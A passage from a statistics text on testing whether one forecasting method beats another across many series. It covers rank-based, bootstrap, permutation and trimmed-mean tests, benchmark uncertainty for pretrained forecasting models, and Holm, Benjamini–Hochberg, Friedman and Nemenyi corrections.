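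Halving each sum gives the average difference of the pair, and the median of the 55 averages is the *Hodges–Lehmann estimate*. In the example it is −1.35, which happens to equal the ordinary median, while the mean is −0.35. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is an estimate of the population's *pseudo-median*, the value that the average of two randomly chosen differences is equally likely to fall above or below.

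The same list provides a confidence interval. Dropping the eight lowest and eight highest averages gives a 95% interval from −2.0 to 3.9, which includes zero, as expected with p = 0.084. Dropping ten from each end gives a 91.6% interval from −1.85 to −0.5. The upper end falls so sharply because the ten highest averages are the ten that include the +10.

### What happens without symmetry

If the differences are symmetric, their mean, median and pseudo-median are equal, so the t-test, Wilcoxon's test and the sign test all concern the same quantity and differ mainly in power. With normal differences, Wilcoxon's test needs only about 5% more series than the t-test for the same power. With differences from the heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the t-test needs about 1.9 times as many series as Wilcoxon's test and 1.6 times as many as the sign test. All three tests still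 keep their false-positive rates near or below 5% in this case.

Without symmetry, the three quantities can differ. Suppose the difference on each series is an exponential variable with mean 1, from which we subtract 1. The mean difference is zero, so neither method has the lower average error. But 63% of the differences are negative, and the sum of two randomly chosen differences is negative 59% of the time. With 100 series, Wilcoxon's test is significant at the 5% level in about 38% of samples and the sign test in about 71%, nearly always in favour of A. With 1,000 series, Wilcoxon's test is almost always significant. The t-test's rejection rate stays close to 5%.

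These are false positives if the analyst writes that A has the lower average error, but not if the question is how A does on a typical series, because A is slightly better there.

The pseudo-median can also differ from the median. If we shift the same exponential differences so that their median is zero, each method wins on half the series, but the sum of two differences is positive about 60% of the time, so Wilcoxon's test will tend to favour B. Only the sign test tests the median without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

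*The utilization of the Wilcoxon test to compare forecasting methods* (1989), an early note in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, recommended the test as less restrictive about the nature of the errors and less susceptible to outliers. It is less susceptible to outliers, but it is not always less restrictive, because Wilcoxon's test of a mean or median requires symmetry and the t-test does not when n is large. Benavoli and colleagues point out that strict use would require testing for symmetry first, which they consider cumbersome. Passing such a test would not prove symmetry either, so hardly anyone runs one. Their Bayesian version avoids the assumption by estimating how often the sum of two differences is positive. That quantity is well defined for a distribution of any shape, but it does not measure the mean difference.

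Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, describe the two rank-based tests as complements to the standard tests, neither better nor worse. Both are exact in small samples and allow the differences to vary in spread, which suits collections in which some series are far noisier than others.

### TimesFM-3 against the classical methods

Ebrahim and colleagues' study shows how often the choice of test matters in practice. They simulated nine kinds of series, including simple autoregressive series, seasonal series, and series with a sudden jump in level, growth that levels off or intermittent demand. They generated 200 series of each kind at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, for a total of 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. TimesFM-3 and the classical methods then forecast the next 12 values of every series.

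The five classical methods were the seasonal naive rule, Theta (the winner of the M3 competition), automatic versions of exponential smoothing (AutoETS) and of autoregressive models (AutoARIMA), and the average of the Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA forecasts. Testing against each method in 36 scenarios gave 180 comparisons. For each comparison, Ebrahim and colleagues ran Wilcoxon's test on the 200 differences in MASE and reported the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. They then corrected for the number of tests.

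They fixed the processes, methods, error measures, tests and five hypotheses in a written protocol before producing any forecast. This prevents an analyst from running several tests and reporting the most favourable one. The evidence for the timing is imperfect because the first public copy dates from a day after the forecasts. Still, none of the five hypotheses held without qualification, which would be surprising if the protocol had been written to fit the results.

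Of the 180 comparisons, 132 were significant, and 113 of those favoured TimesFM-3. AutoARIMA was the closest opponent: TimesFM-3 won 11 comparisons against it and lost 9. The median Hodges–Lehmann estimate was −0.010 MASE against AutoARIMA and −0.227 against Theta, where a negative value favours TimesFM-3. A sample of 200 series is too small to detect a gap as small as the one with AutoARIMA. The detection limit was about 6% of AutoARIMA's error in the median scenario, but it varied from about 2% to 13% between scenarios because the standard error ranged from 0.8% to 4.8%.

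The t-test agreed with Wilcoxon's test in 163 of the 180 comparisons, but many of the gaps were large enough for any reasonable test to detect. Four of the 17 disagreements were the comparisons between TimesFM-3 and the naive rule on intermittent demand, one for each length. In all four, the t-test favoured TimesFM-3 with p below 0.0001, while Wilcoxon's test found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.92. TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate than the naive rule on 64.5% to 72.0% of the 200 series, so a sign test would favour the naive rule at every length, also with p below 0.0001.

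This pattern arises because a sale occurs in 30% of periods, so the last observed value is zero on about 70% of series. On those series the naive rule forecasts zero throughout, which is the best possible forecast under MASE, and TimesFM-3 loses narrowly by forecasting slightly above zero. On the other 30%, the naive rule forecasts a sale of about five units in every one of the 12 periods. Its average error is then about 4.2 units, compared with 1.5 for a forecast of zero.

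In a simplified version of the simulation, TimesFM-3 has 140 small losses and 60 large gains. The losses take ranks 1 to 140, which add up to 9,870, and the gains take ranks 141 to 200, which add up to 10,230. The sums are nearly equal, so Wilcoxon's p is about 0.83. But this balance depends on how often sales occur. If they occurred in 40% of periods, there would be 120 losses and 80 gains, and the test would clearly favour TimesFM-3. At 20%, it would clearly favour the naive rule. The neutral result is therefore due to the simulation's demand rate and is not evidence that the two methods perform alike.

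The tests tend to agree on less extreme data. Ebrahim and colleagues also compared the methods on 1,000 monthly series from M4, the successor to the M3 competition. They averaged each series' errors over up to three forecast dates, so each series entered the test once. TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.914. The sign-test p-values in the table are calculated from the reported shares and are not corrected for multiple tests.

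| Opponent | Opponent's mean MASE | Series on which TimesFM-3 is better | Sign test p | Wilcoxon, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.280 | 80.1% | below 0.0001 | significant |
| Theta | 0.970 | 56.8% | below 0.0001 | significant |
| AutoETS | 0.951 | 54.1% | 0.01 | significant |
| AutoARIMA | 0.923 | 52.6% | 0.11 | p = 0.27 |
| Average of the three | 0.907 | 48.5% | 0.36 | p = 0.27 |

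TimesFM-3 has a lower mean error than each of the first four opponents and beats each of them on more than half the series. It does slightly worse than the average of the three on both measures.

### Which test to choose

Demšar argues that the choice of test should depend on what the analyst intends to measure as well as on statistical safety. For forecasts, it usually depends on whether the total error matters. A retailer that pays for every unit of excess stock bears the sum of the errors over all products, so a large loss on one product can cancel small gains on fifty. The retailer needs a test of the mean, even if the differences are so skewed that the t-test must be replaced by a more robust one. A researcher who claims that a method does better on a typical series should use a rank-based test, and so should someone choosing a default method for users who each have one series. The sign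 test suits claims about the share of series on which a method wins, and any case where the differences are clearly skewed. Wilcoxon's test is preferable when the differences are roughly symmetric, because it has more power.

Demšar generally prefers methods that behave well on as many problems as possible, and he objects to averages because one total failure can outweigh fair results everywhere else. This is reasonable for unrelated data sets but less convincing for a company's 3,000 products, whose costs add up in the same accounts.

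Whether outliers justify a rank-based test depends on where they come from. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained models, on data from January 2026 onwards. It uses Wilcoxon's test instead of the t-test because MASE is strongly skewed across series. One of its 47 electricity series recorded hydropower generation in a Danish region with practically no hydropower. The values were all zero except for a single reading of 0.000001, so the divisor in MASE was about a billionth. Two neural models forecast small positive amounts and had MASE values of about 400 million and 60 million. This series changed the group's mean MASE by six orders of magnitude, but the conclusion from ranks was the same with and without it.

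The ranks gave the sensible answer in this case, since wrongly forecasting a trace of hydropower has no practical importance. But the error measure caused the problem, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi also fixed it there, by excluding any series with fewer than three distinct values in its history. Skewness in MASE is not itself a good reason to prefer Wilcoxon's test, because the test's result applies to the mean or median difference only if the differences are symmetric.

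Ranks can hide large errors that are real and matter to the user. Ebrahim and colleagues tested the methods on 101 monthly US economic series, forecasting from January 2025 to June 2026. The median MASE was nearly the same for TimesFM-3 (0.426) and AutoARIMA (0.411), but the means were 0.607 and 0.540. On a few series, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far. Wilcoxon's test showed no significant difference between the two methods. A bank that relied on the interest-rate forecasts would care more about these failures than about the typical series.

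Reporting all three results is useful when they disagree, as long as the analyst has named the main test in advance. Picking the smallest of the three p-values afterwards raises the false-positive rate. Comparisons of more than two methods need other tests, such as the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, which rank all the methods on each series.

### Ranks and dependence

Rank-based tests do not protect against shared shocks. In the earlier case of 100 series with a correlation of 0.1, where the t-test has a false-positive rate of 57%, Wilcoxon's test falsely rejects in a little over half of samples and the sign test in a little under half. Diebold and Lopez consider the need for independence the main drawback of both tests, and note that corrections for forecasts several steps ahead can reduce power considerably.

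As with the t-test, the remedy is to test the averages over the series at each date. In the earlier example, one of the eight quarterly averages is exactly zero, and dropping it leaves seven. Then W⁺ = 7 and W⁻ = 21, and Wilcoxon's two-sided p is 0.30, close to the t-test's 0.32. With five dates or fewer, neither rank-based test can reach the 5% level, so only the t-test on the date averages can find a significant difference.

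## Bootstrap, permutation and transformed differences

Rank-based tests are more stable because they discard the sizes of the differences, but a retailer whose costs rise with every unit of error needs those sizes. Resampling the series (the bootstrap) or randomly flipping the signs of the differences (a permutation test) keeps the sizes and avoids the t distribution. Trimming extreme differences or taking logarithms of the errors also uses the sizes, but it changes the quantity being estimated, sometimes enough to reverse the result.

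### Resampling the series

The *bootstrap* estimates how much the mean difference would vary from sample to sample by treating the observed series as if they were the population. The analyst

1. draws n series at random from the n in the table, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all;
2. computes the mean difference over the drawn series;
3. repeats both steps many times, for example 10,000;
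4. builds a confidence interval from the resampled means.

Each bootstrap draw takes a whole row of the table, with both methods' errors, which preserves the pairing. If series in the same region share shocks, the analyst draws whole regions instead. The bootstrap also works for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the ratio of two average errors. Ebrahim and colleagues used bootstrap intervals for their summaries across scenarios, including how far each method's error rose above the best method's.

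The easiest interval to compute from the resampled means is the *percentile interval*, the range that contains the middle 95% of them. It tends to be too narrow in small samples.

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* interval uses other percentiles of the same resampled means, chosen with two corrections. The bias correction depends on the share of resampled means below the observed mean, which would be one half without bias. The acceleration is γ/(6√n), where γ is the skewness of the differences. Positive skewness moves both ends of the interval up.

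The *studentised* interval needs a standard error for every resample. If d̄* and s* are the mean and standard deviation of one resample, the analyst computes

t* = (d̄* − d̄) / (s* / √n)

and uses the percentiles of t* in place of the cut-offs from the t distribution. The interval runs from d̄ − t*₉₇.₅ × s/√n to d̄ − t*₂.₅ × s/√n, where the subscripts are percentiles. When the differences are skewed to the right, t has a long negative tail. The values of t* have one too, so the upper end of the interval moves further out.

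If the differences have enough finite moments, the error in each tail shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the bias-corrected and studentised intervals, but only 1/√n for the percentile interval and the t-test. With a few hundred moderately skewed differences, the studentised interval is therefore a good alternative to the t-test for questions about the mean.

### The bootstrap on ten series

In the running example, A wins on nine series and loses by 10 on the tenth. Resamples differ mostly in how often they include the tenth series.

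| Copies of the tenth series | Share of resamples | Typical mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | −1.50 |
| 1 | 39% | −0.35 |
| 2 | 19% | +0.80 |
| 3 or more | 7% | +1.95 or higher |

Within each of the first three rows, the resampled means have a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so they form separate clusters 1.15 apart. B has the lower average error in about 28% of resamples, and nearly all of those resamples contain the tenth series at least twice. The intervals differ widely.

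| 95% interval for the mean difference | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | −3.0 | 2.3 |
| Percentile | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Bias-corrected and accelerated | −1.6 | 3.5 or 4.0 |
| Studentised | −2.0 | about 9 |

All four intervals include zero. The bias-corrected interval uses roughly the 8th and 99.8th percentiles of the resampled means. Its upper end falls near a gap between two clusters of these means, so it can be 3.5 or 4.0 depending on how the software counts resampled means that exactly equal the observed one.

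The studentised interval extends so far upward because some resamples leave out the tenth series. Their means are far below the observed mean of −0.35 and their standard errors are only about 0.2, so their t* values are typically around −6, and the 2.5th percentile of t* is about −8. With an observed standard error of 1.17, the upper end is about −0.35 + 8 × 1.17 ≈ 9. An upper end this high is a reasonable warning, but ten series are still too few to trust any of these intervals.

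### When the sample lacks the tail

The bootstrap cannot account for extreme values that are missing from the sample. In the earlier example of a method that gains 1 on 99% of series and loses 99 on the rest, about 60% of samples of 50 series contain no loss. Every resample from such a sample has a mean of −1, so the percentile interval has zero width. Drawing more resamples reduces only the simulation error.

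The bootstrap also fails when the differences have infinite variance, however many series there are. In a large collection, any given series is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37%, and appears more than once in 26%. This does no harm if the variance is finite, because each series then has a negligible share of the total spread. If the variance is infinite, the largest few differences keep a substantial share as n grows, so the resampled means depend on how often those few series appear. Drawing far fewer than n series each time can solve this in theory, but the analyst then has to choose how many to draw, and changing the error measure is usually simpler.

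### Flipping the signs

When the two methods' errors are exchangeable, a difference of +10 is as likely as one of −10. The *sign-flip permutation test* uses this symmetry. It keeps the absolute size of every difference, attaches plus and minus signs in every possible way, and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Wilcoxon's test does the same with ranks in place of the differences.

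The ten series have 1,024 possible patterns of signs, and the observed differences add up to −3.5. The total is at least 3.5 away from zero in 934 patterns, so p is 934/1,024, or 0.91. The sign of the difference of 10 largely determines the total. When it is positive, the other nine differences bring the total closer to zero than 3.5 in only 45 of 512 patterns, and the same is true when it is negative. In 16 of the 934 patterns, the total is exactly 3.5 away from zero, and software that misses these because of rounding error gives a p of 0.90.

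The t-test's p-value for the same data is 0.77. Flipping signs does not change the sum of the squared differences, so t always rises with the mean, and a permutation test based on t gives the same p-value as one based on the mean. The permutation test differs from the t-test only in its reference distribution.

In the earlier case where A wins on all ten series and the tenth difference is −100, the t-test gives p = 0.28. The permutation test gives 2/1,024, or 0.002, because only two of the 1,024 sign patterns, all minus and all plus, produce a total that far from zero.

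This is strong evidence against the test's null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric around zero. Under that hypothesis, the test is exact for any number of series, even if the variance is infinite. When the differences are skewed, it is not a valid test of equal means. If A is usually slightly better and occasionally much worse, a sample that contains none of A's large losses gives a tiny p-value in both the permutation test and the t-test. In large samples with finite variance, the two tests give nearly the same p-values, and skewness affects them in nearly the same way.

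Listing every sign pattern becomes impractical beyond about 25 series, so software draws patterns at random. Urbano and colleagues calculate that estimating a p-value of 0.05 with a standard error of 1% of its value takes 190,000 random patterns. They used a million. If the series share shocks at each date, the analyst should flip the signs of all the differences for a date together.

### Trimmed means

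A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest differences and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end of the ten differences removes −2.5 and +10, which changes the mean from −0.35 to −1.375.

Running an ordinary t-test on the eight remaining values would be wrong, because the analyst removed the others for being extreme. The standard correction first replaces each trimmed value by the nearest one kept, so −2.5 becomes −2.2 and +10 becomes −0.5. The standard deviation of the resulting ten values, s_w, is 0.665. If g is the number of values trimmed from each end, the test statistic is

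t = (1 − 2g/n) × trimmed mean / (s_w / √n)

with n − 2g − 1 degrees of freedom. Here t is −5.2 with seven degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.001. The uncorrected test on eight values would give −6.5.

The result is highly significant because the test now concerns the middle 80% of the population, where A's failures hardly count. When the differences are symmetric, the trimmed mean estimates the same quantity as the mean, and trimming protects efficiently against heavy tails. With skewed differences, the two estimate different quantities. The earlier exponential differences have a population mean of zero but a 10% trimmed mean of −0.17, so with enough series a trimmed test would almost always favour A.

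Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy*, show that the amount of trimming can determine whether experts' adjustments look harmful or helpful. At the consumer goods manufacturer mentioned earlier, experts had adjusted 4,779 monthly forecasts from a statistical system. For the upward adjustments, the average percentage error rose from 38.9% before adjustment to 61.5% after it. With 2% trimming, it rose only from 31.0% to 40.6%. The median, which is equivalent to the maximum possible trimming, fell from 25.5% to 20.7%.

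An analyst who uses a trimmed mean should choose the share to trim before seeing the results and describe the target as the average over the middle of the distribution.

### Averaging ratios of errors

Davydenko and Fildes recommend using the ratio of the two methods' errors instead of the difference. In the earlier example with ratios of 0.5 and 2, the arithmetic mean of 1.25 makes A look 25% worse. Dividing B's error by A's gives the same mean, so B looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases.

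For each series, the ratio r is A's mean absolute error (MAE) divided by B's over the held-out period. The geometric mean of the n ratios is

exp(mean of ln r) = exp(mean of (ln MAE of A − ln MAE of B))

so testing whether the geometric mean is 1 is the same as testing whether the mean difference in log errors is zero. A paired t-test on the logs does this. The divisor in MASE cancels from each ratio, so a short or nearly flat history cannot give a series extra weight. Davydenko and Fildes also weight each series by its number of forecasts, which differs between products in their data. They use Wilcoxon's test on the weighted logs if these are symmetric, and the sign test if not.

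On the manufacturer's data, the geometric mean ratio of adjusted to unadjusted errors was 0.90, so adjustments reduced the error by 10% on average. The ratio was 0.96 for upward adjustments and 0.71 for downward ones. Davydenko and Fildes report Wilcoxon p-values below 0.01 for all adjustments together and below 0.05 for the upward ones. Trimming 5% from each end changed the overall ratio only from 0.90 to 0.89, because taking logs had already made the distribution more symmetric.

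Suppose B's MAE is 10 on all ten series, so A's MAEs are 9, 8, 8.5 and so on, with 20 on the tenth. The geometric mean ratio of A's MAE to B's is 0.92. A t-test on the log ratios gives t = −0.89 and p = 0.40, compared with p = 0.77 for the ordinary differences, because the logarithm shrinks the one large loss relative to the small gains.

Taking logs also changes the quantity being tested. If A's error on the tenth series were 25, its average error would be 1.5% higher than B's, but the geometric mean ratio would still favour A by about 6%. The geometric mean measures a typical proportional change, with equal weight for every series. That may suit a researcher comparing methods on unrelated data sets, but a company whose costs are proportional to its total error should test the ordinary differences in cost.

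The quantity being estimated also changes when the held-out period is short. Suppose each series has only one forecast, and A's errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom while B's are normal with the same variance. The two methods have the same root mean squared error, and A's mean absolute error is 20% lower. Davydenko and Fildes calculate a geometric mean ratio of about 0.69, which makes A look 31% better, because the logarithm gives heavy weight to A's many very small errors. They found this bias negligible with more than about four or five forecasts per series.

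Taking logs fails when a method's MAE is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the intermittent-demand simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, a sale occurs in 30% of periods, so the chance of no sales in 12 held-out periods is 0.7¹², or 1.4%. A method that always forecasts zero would therefore have an MAE of zero on about three of the 200 series.

Davydenko and Fildes suggest replacing a zero MAE with a small number such as 0.001 and then trimming enough to remove the affected series. The trimming is essential because the result otherwise depends on which small number is used. Suppose A and B both have an MAE of 1 on each of 100 series, except that A has an MAE of zero on one of them. Without trimming, replacing the zero with 0.001 makes A look 7% better overall, and replacing it with 0.000001 makes A look 13% better. If more than roughly 30% of the series have a zero MAE, Davydenko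 and Fildes report how often each method wins instead of the ratio.

### A comparison on search-engine scores

Urbano and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these tests, with more than 500 million p-values, but they used scores for search engines. Researchers compare two engines by scoring both on the same topics, much as forecasters compare two methods on the same series. Urbano and colleagues modeled the scores of real engines from research competitions, including how strongly two engines' scores moved together, so they could simulate scores on any number of new topics.

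To measure false positives, they gave both simulated engines the same distribution of scores, so their true means were equal. They then drew 25, 50 or 100 topics and ran the t-test, Wilcoxon's test, the sign test, the permutation test and a bootstrap test. Their bootstrap test uses the *shift method*, which shifts the resampled means to average zero and counts how many are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. On the ten forecasting series, this test would give a p-value of about 0.64.

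| Test, with 50 topics | False positives at the 5% level | False positives at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 5% | 1% |
| Permutation | 5% | 1% |
| Bootstrap, shift method | 5.9% | 1.4% |

Wilcoxon's test and the sign test produced too many false positives on most measures, again because the differences are not symmetric, and the excess grew with the number of topics. The bootstrap test had the highest power in most settings, especially with few topics, but partly because it rejected too easily in general. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for means and the permutation test for other statistics, and advise against the other three.

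In their simulations with 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01 in one common score, the t-test was significant 9.5% of the time, and about 7% of those significant results favoured the worse engine. When power is this low, a significant result is weak evidence even about which method is better.

The finding about the bootstrap also applies to forecasts, because it follows from arithmetic. The resampled means have a standard error that is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and their distribution lacks the thicker tails of the t distribution. With 50 normally distributed differences, the shift method therefore rejects at the 5% level when |t| exceeds about 1.96 × √(49/50), or 1.94. That happens 5.8% of the time, close to the simulated 5.9%. With ten series the rate would be almost 10%. The studentised bootstrap corrects both problems, but Urbano and colleagues did not test it.

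The t-test's good results on search engines carry over less well to forecasting. Search scores lie between 0 and 1, whereas MASE has no upper limit. Giving both engines the same distribution of scores also keeps the differences fairly symmetric, but the errors of two forecasting methods can have different distributions. The permutation test does not really protect against the skewness that made the t-test unreliable in Müller's simulations. The search engine results are a better guide to comparisons on sMAPE, which is also bounded, or between two variants of one model.

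The simulated topics were also independent, so the study provides no evidence about series that share shocks. The warning about using Wilcoxon's test and the sign test to test means applies at least as strongly to forecasts, whose errors are often more skewed.

### Uncertainty in forecasting benchmarks

Large public benchmarks that rank pretrained forecasting models differ in how they report uncertainty. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks from 96 data sets. For each task, it averages a model's errors over all the series and test periods, so n is the number of tasks. It compares two models by the share of tasks each wins and by a *skill score*, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, which keeps a single task from dominating and keeps the score finite when one error is zero.

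They put a 95% percentile interval from 1,000 resamples of the tasks around both the win rate and the skill score. A difference counts as significant if the win rate interval excludes 50% or the skill score interval excludes zero. Percentile intervals tend to be too narrow, but this hardly matters with 100 tasks, because the same calculation as for the search engines gives a false positive rate of about 5.4% for normal differences.

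In the published results for quantile forecasts, Amazon's Chronos-2 was significantly ahead of the other models. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 followed with skill scores of 42.6% and 42.2% relative to the seasonal naive method, and Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could come second with a different set of tasks. Shchur and Ansari also helped develop Chronos-2. The intervals cannot show whether the choice of tasks favors one model, although the ranking barely changed when every field of application had equal weight.

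If a model was trained on data from a task, the benchmark replaces its result on that task with the result of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This applied to 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, so it ties with Chronos-Bolt on those 28 tasks by construction. The ties affect the interval for the difference between the two models by pulling the measured difference towards zero.

Other researchers have begun to report these intervals. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) uses them to describe its model as comparable to Chronos-2 and one version of Toto 2.0, and better than the remaining competitors. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the leaderboard had 29 methods by September 2026, and the paper's own model ranked sixth, 1.1 points above a related model. A reader needs the paired interval to judge a lead of that size, because the separate scores do not show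 how strongly the two models' errors are correlated.

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) scored models on 97 tasks, each a combination of data set, frequency and forecast horizon, and reported average errors and ranks without confidence intervals. Salesforce's GIFT-Eval leaderboard later switched to MASE and geometric means. *t0* (2026), a paper on a pretrained model, describes the current score as the geometric mean over the 97 tasks of each model's error relative to the seasonal naive method. Every task has the same weight, although one covers 48,000 series and several cover at most 22. The score therefore measures performance on a typical task, and a bootstrap over tasks estimates how it would change with other tasks.

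Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, calculated their own intervals for GIFT-Eval. Because some of the 97 cases use the same data at different horizons, they grouped the cases into 55 clusters by data set and frequency and resampled whole clusters 10,000 times. They drew the 34 clusters with one horizon separately from the 21 with three, so that every resample had 97 cases. For each resample they computed the ratio of two models' overall scores.

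Their own model was statistically indistinguishable from Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1, since every 95% interval for the ratio included 1. The intervals may still be too narrow, because the 55 clusters come from only 23 data sets, and the same data at hourly and daily frequency are in separate clusters.

On another benchmark, TIME, Wen and colleagues compared two versions of their model trained on different data. The versions had MASE scores of 0.660 and 0.669, and the interval for the ratio of the scores excluded 1. Chronos-2 also scored 0.660, yet Wen and colleagues describe their model's results as indistinguishable from those of the leading models. A gap of 0.009 can be significant between two versions of one model, whose errors rise and fall together across tasks, but not between two unrelated models.

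## Comparing more than two methods

Comparing every pair of ten forecasting methods takes 45 tests. If all ten methods are equally accurate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. In practice the tests are not independent, because each method appears in nine of them. When the methods' errors are equally variable and equally correlated, the chance falls to about 63%, which is still far above 5%.

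Most comparisons involve more than one test. The M3 organisers scored 24 methods on five error measures, which makes 276 pairs and 1,380 possible tests. If no two methods differed, about 69 of these would be significant at the 5% level. Separate tests for each forecast horizon, or for yearly and monthly series, multiply the number again.

An analyst who runs only one test can have the same problem. Suppose someone tries nine new methods, picks the one with the lowest average error and tests only that one against the old benchmark. If all ten methods are equally accurate, the winner will appear significantly better than the benchmark about 13% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a method chosen beforehand. This happens because the analyst already compared nine methods on the same data to pick the winner. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls this reuse data snooping and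 considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to analyse. It also happens across papers, when many researchers try their methods on the same public collection and each counts only their own tests.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps it at or below 5% by running each of the m tests at a significance level of 0.05/m. This works however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

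Sture Holm published a better version in 1979. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. The table shows an example in which a paper compares a new method with six other methods. Bold marks the cut-offs that each p-value meets.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
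| 0.001 | **0.0083** | **0.0083** | **0.0083** |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | **0.0100** | **0.0167** |
| 0.011 | 0.0083 | **0.0125** | **0.0250** |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | **0.0333** |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five of the six differences are significant. Bonferroni leaves one and Holm three.

Holm's cut-offs get looser, but the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. Suppose four of the six null hypotheses are true. When the analyst first reaches a true one, at most the two false ones have been tested before it, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the four true hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.0125 or less, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni's rejects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's is mainly useful for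 confidence intervals, where it is easier to apply.

The procedure in the last column controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed it in 1995. If the analyst declares every difference with a p-value up to some cut-off c significant, about m × c of them could be false positives. With c = 0.030, that is 6 × 0.030 = 0.18 out of four declared differences, or 4.5%. With c = 0.045, it is 0.27 out of five, or 5.4%, which is too high. The procedure finds the largest p-value for which this share is at most 5%, then declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant.

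The proof requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. A stricter version, which holds for any dependence between the tests, divides the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For six tests, this divisor is 2.45.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when the analyst is making a long list of differences and can tolerate a few errors in it. Comparing two methods separately at each of Monahan and da Silva's 425 European pollution stations, at the 5% level, would produce about 21 false positives if the methods were equally accurate everywhere. Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.00012 at each station, which would miss most of the real differences. False discovery rate control applies to the list as a whole, so someone who picks the three most interesting stations from it cannot assume that 95% of such picks are right.

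These corrections only work if the p-values are right. When series share shocks, the p-values are far too small, and dividing the cut-off by 45 does not fix that. Skewness also distorts the false-positive rate more at stricter cut-offs. With 50 series and differences whose skewness is 2, the t-test's two-sided false-positive rate is close to 5% at the 5% level. At Bonferroni's cut-off for 45 pairs, 0.11%, it is approximately 0.26%, more than twice the intended rate.

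With ten series, neither the sign test nor Wilcoxon's test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.00195. An analyst who applies Bonferroni or Holm to all 45 pairs of ten methods will therefore find no significant differences at the 5% level, even if one method is the most accurate on every series.

### The Friedman test

Instead of testing pairs, the analyst can rank all the methods together. The usual procedure starts with a test that the economist Milton Friedman devised in 1937. The analyst

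1. ranks the K methods on each series, from 1 for the lowest error to K for the highest;
2. averages each method's ranks over the n series, which gives K mean ranks R₁ to R_K;
3. measures how far the mean ranks are from (K + 1)/2, the value they would all be close to if the methods were equally good.

The statistic, which *MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics, gives in this form, is

χ² = 12n / (K(K + 1)) × (R₁² + … + R_K² − K(K + 1)²/4)

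If every ordering of the methods is equally likely on every series, the Friedman statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of methods.

Suppose five methods A to E have mean ranks of 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.6 on 100 series. Their squares add up to 45.8, and K(K + 1)²/4 is 45, so the statistic is 40 × 0.8 = 32. The 5% cut-off with four degrees of freedom is 9.5, and p is about 0.000002. The methods clearly differ, but the test does not show which ones.

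### Nemenyi's critical difference

Peter Nemenyi's test of 1963 compares the mean ranks pair by pair. If all orderings are equally likely, the difference between two methods' ranks on one series has a variance of K(K + 1)/6. Averaging over n independent series divides this by n. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least the *critical difference* apart:

CD = q × √(K(K + 1) / (6n))

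The multiplier q comes from the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of K normal variables, so the test accounts for all the pairwise comparisons at once. At the 5% level, q is 1.96 for two methods, 2.73 for five and 3.16 for ten.

With five methods and 100 series, the critical difference is 2.73 × √0.05 = 0.61. In the example, A is significantly better than D and E, and B and C are significantly better than E. The gap between B and D is 0.60, just too small to be significant. With 3,003 series, the critical difference falls to 0.11 and all ten pairs differ significantly.

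A gap of 0.11 in average rank is small. If A is slightly better than four equally good methods, it reaches that gap by beating each of them on about 52% of series. With 100 series, the critical difference is 0.61, and A would need to beat each of them on about 62%. The formula for the critical difference also assumes that the series are independent. If shared shocks mean that 3,003 series carry only as much information as about 100 independent ones, the appropriate critical difference is 0.61 instead of 0.11.

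Forecasters often present the same test as *multiple comparisons with the best*. They plot each method's mean rank with an interval of half the critical difference on either side, and a method is significantly worse than the best-ranked one if their intervals do not overlap. For 100 series, A's interval runs from about 2.2 to 2.8. The intervals are for comparing methods with each other and are not 95% confidence intervals for each mean rank.

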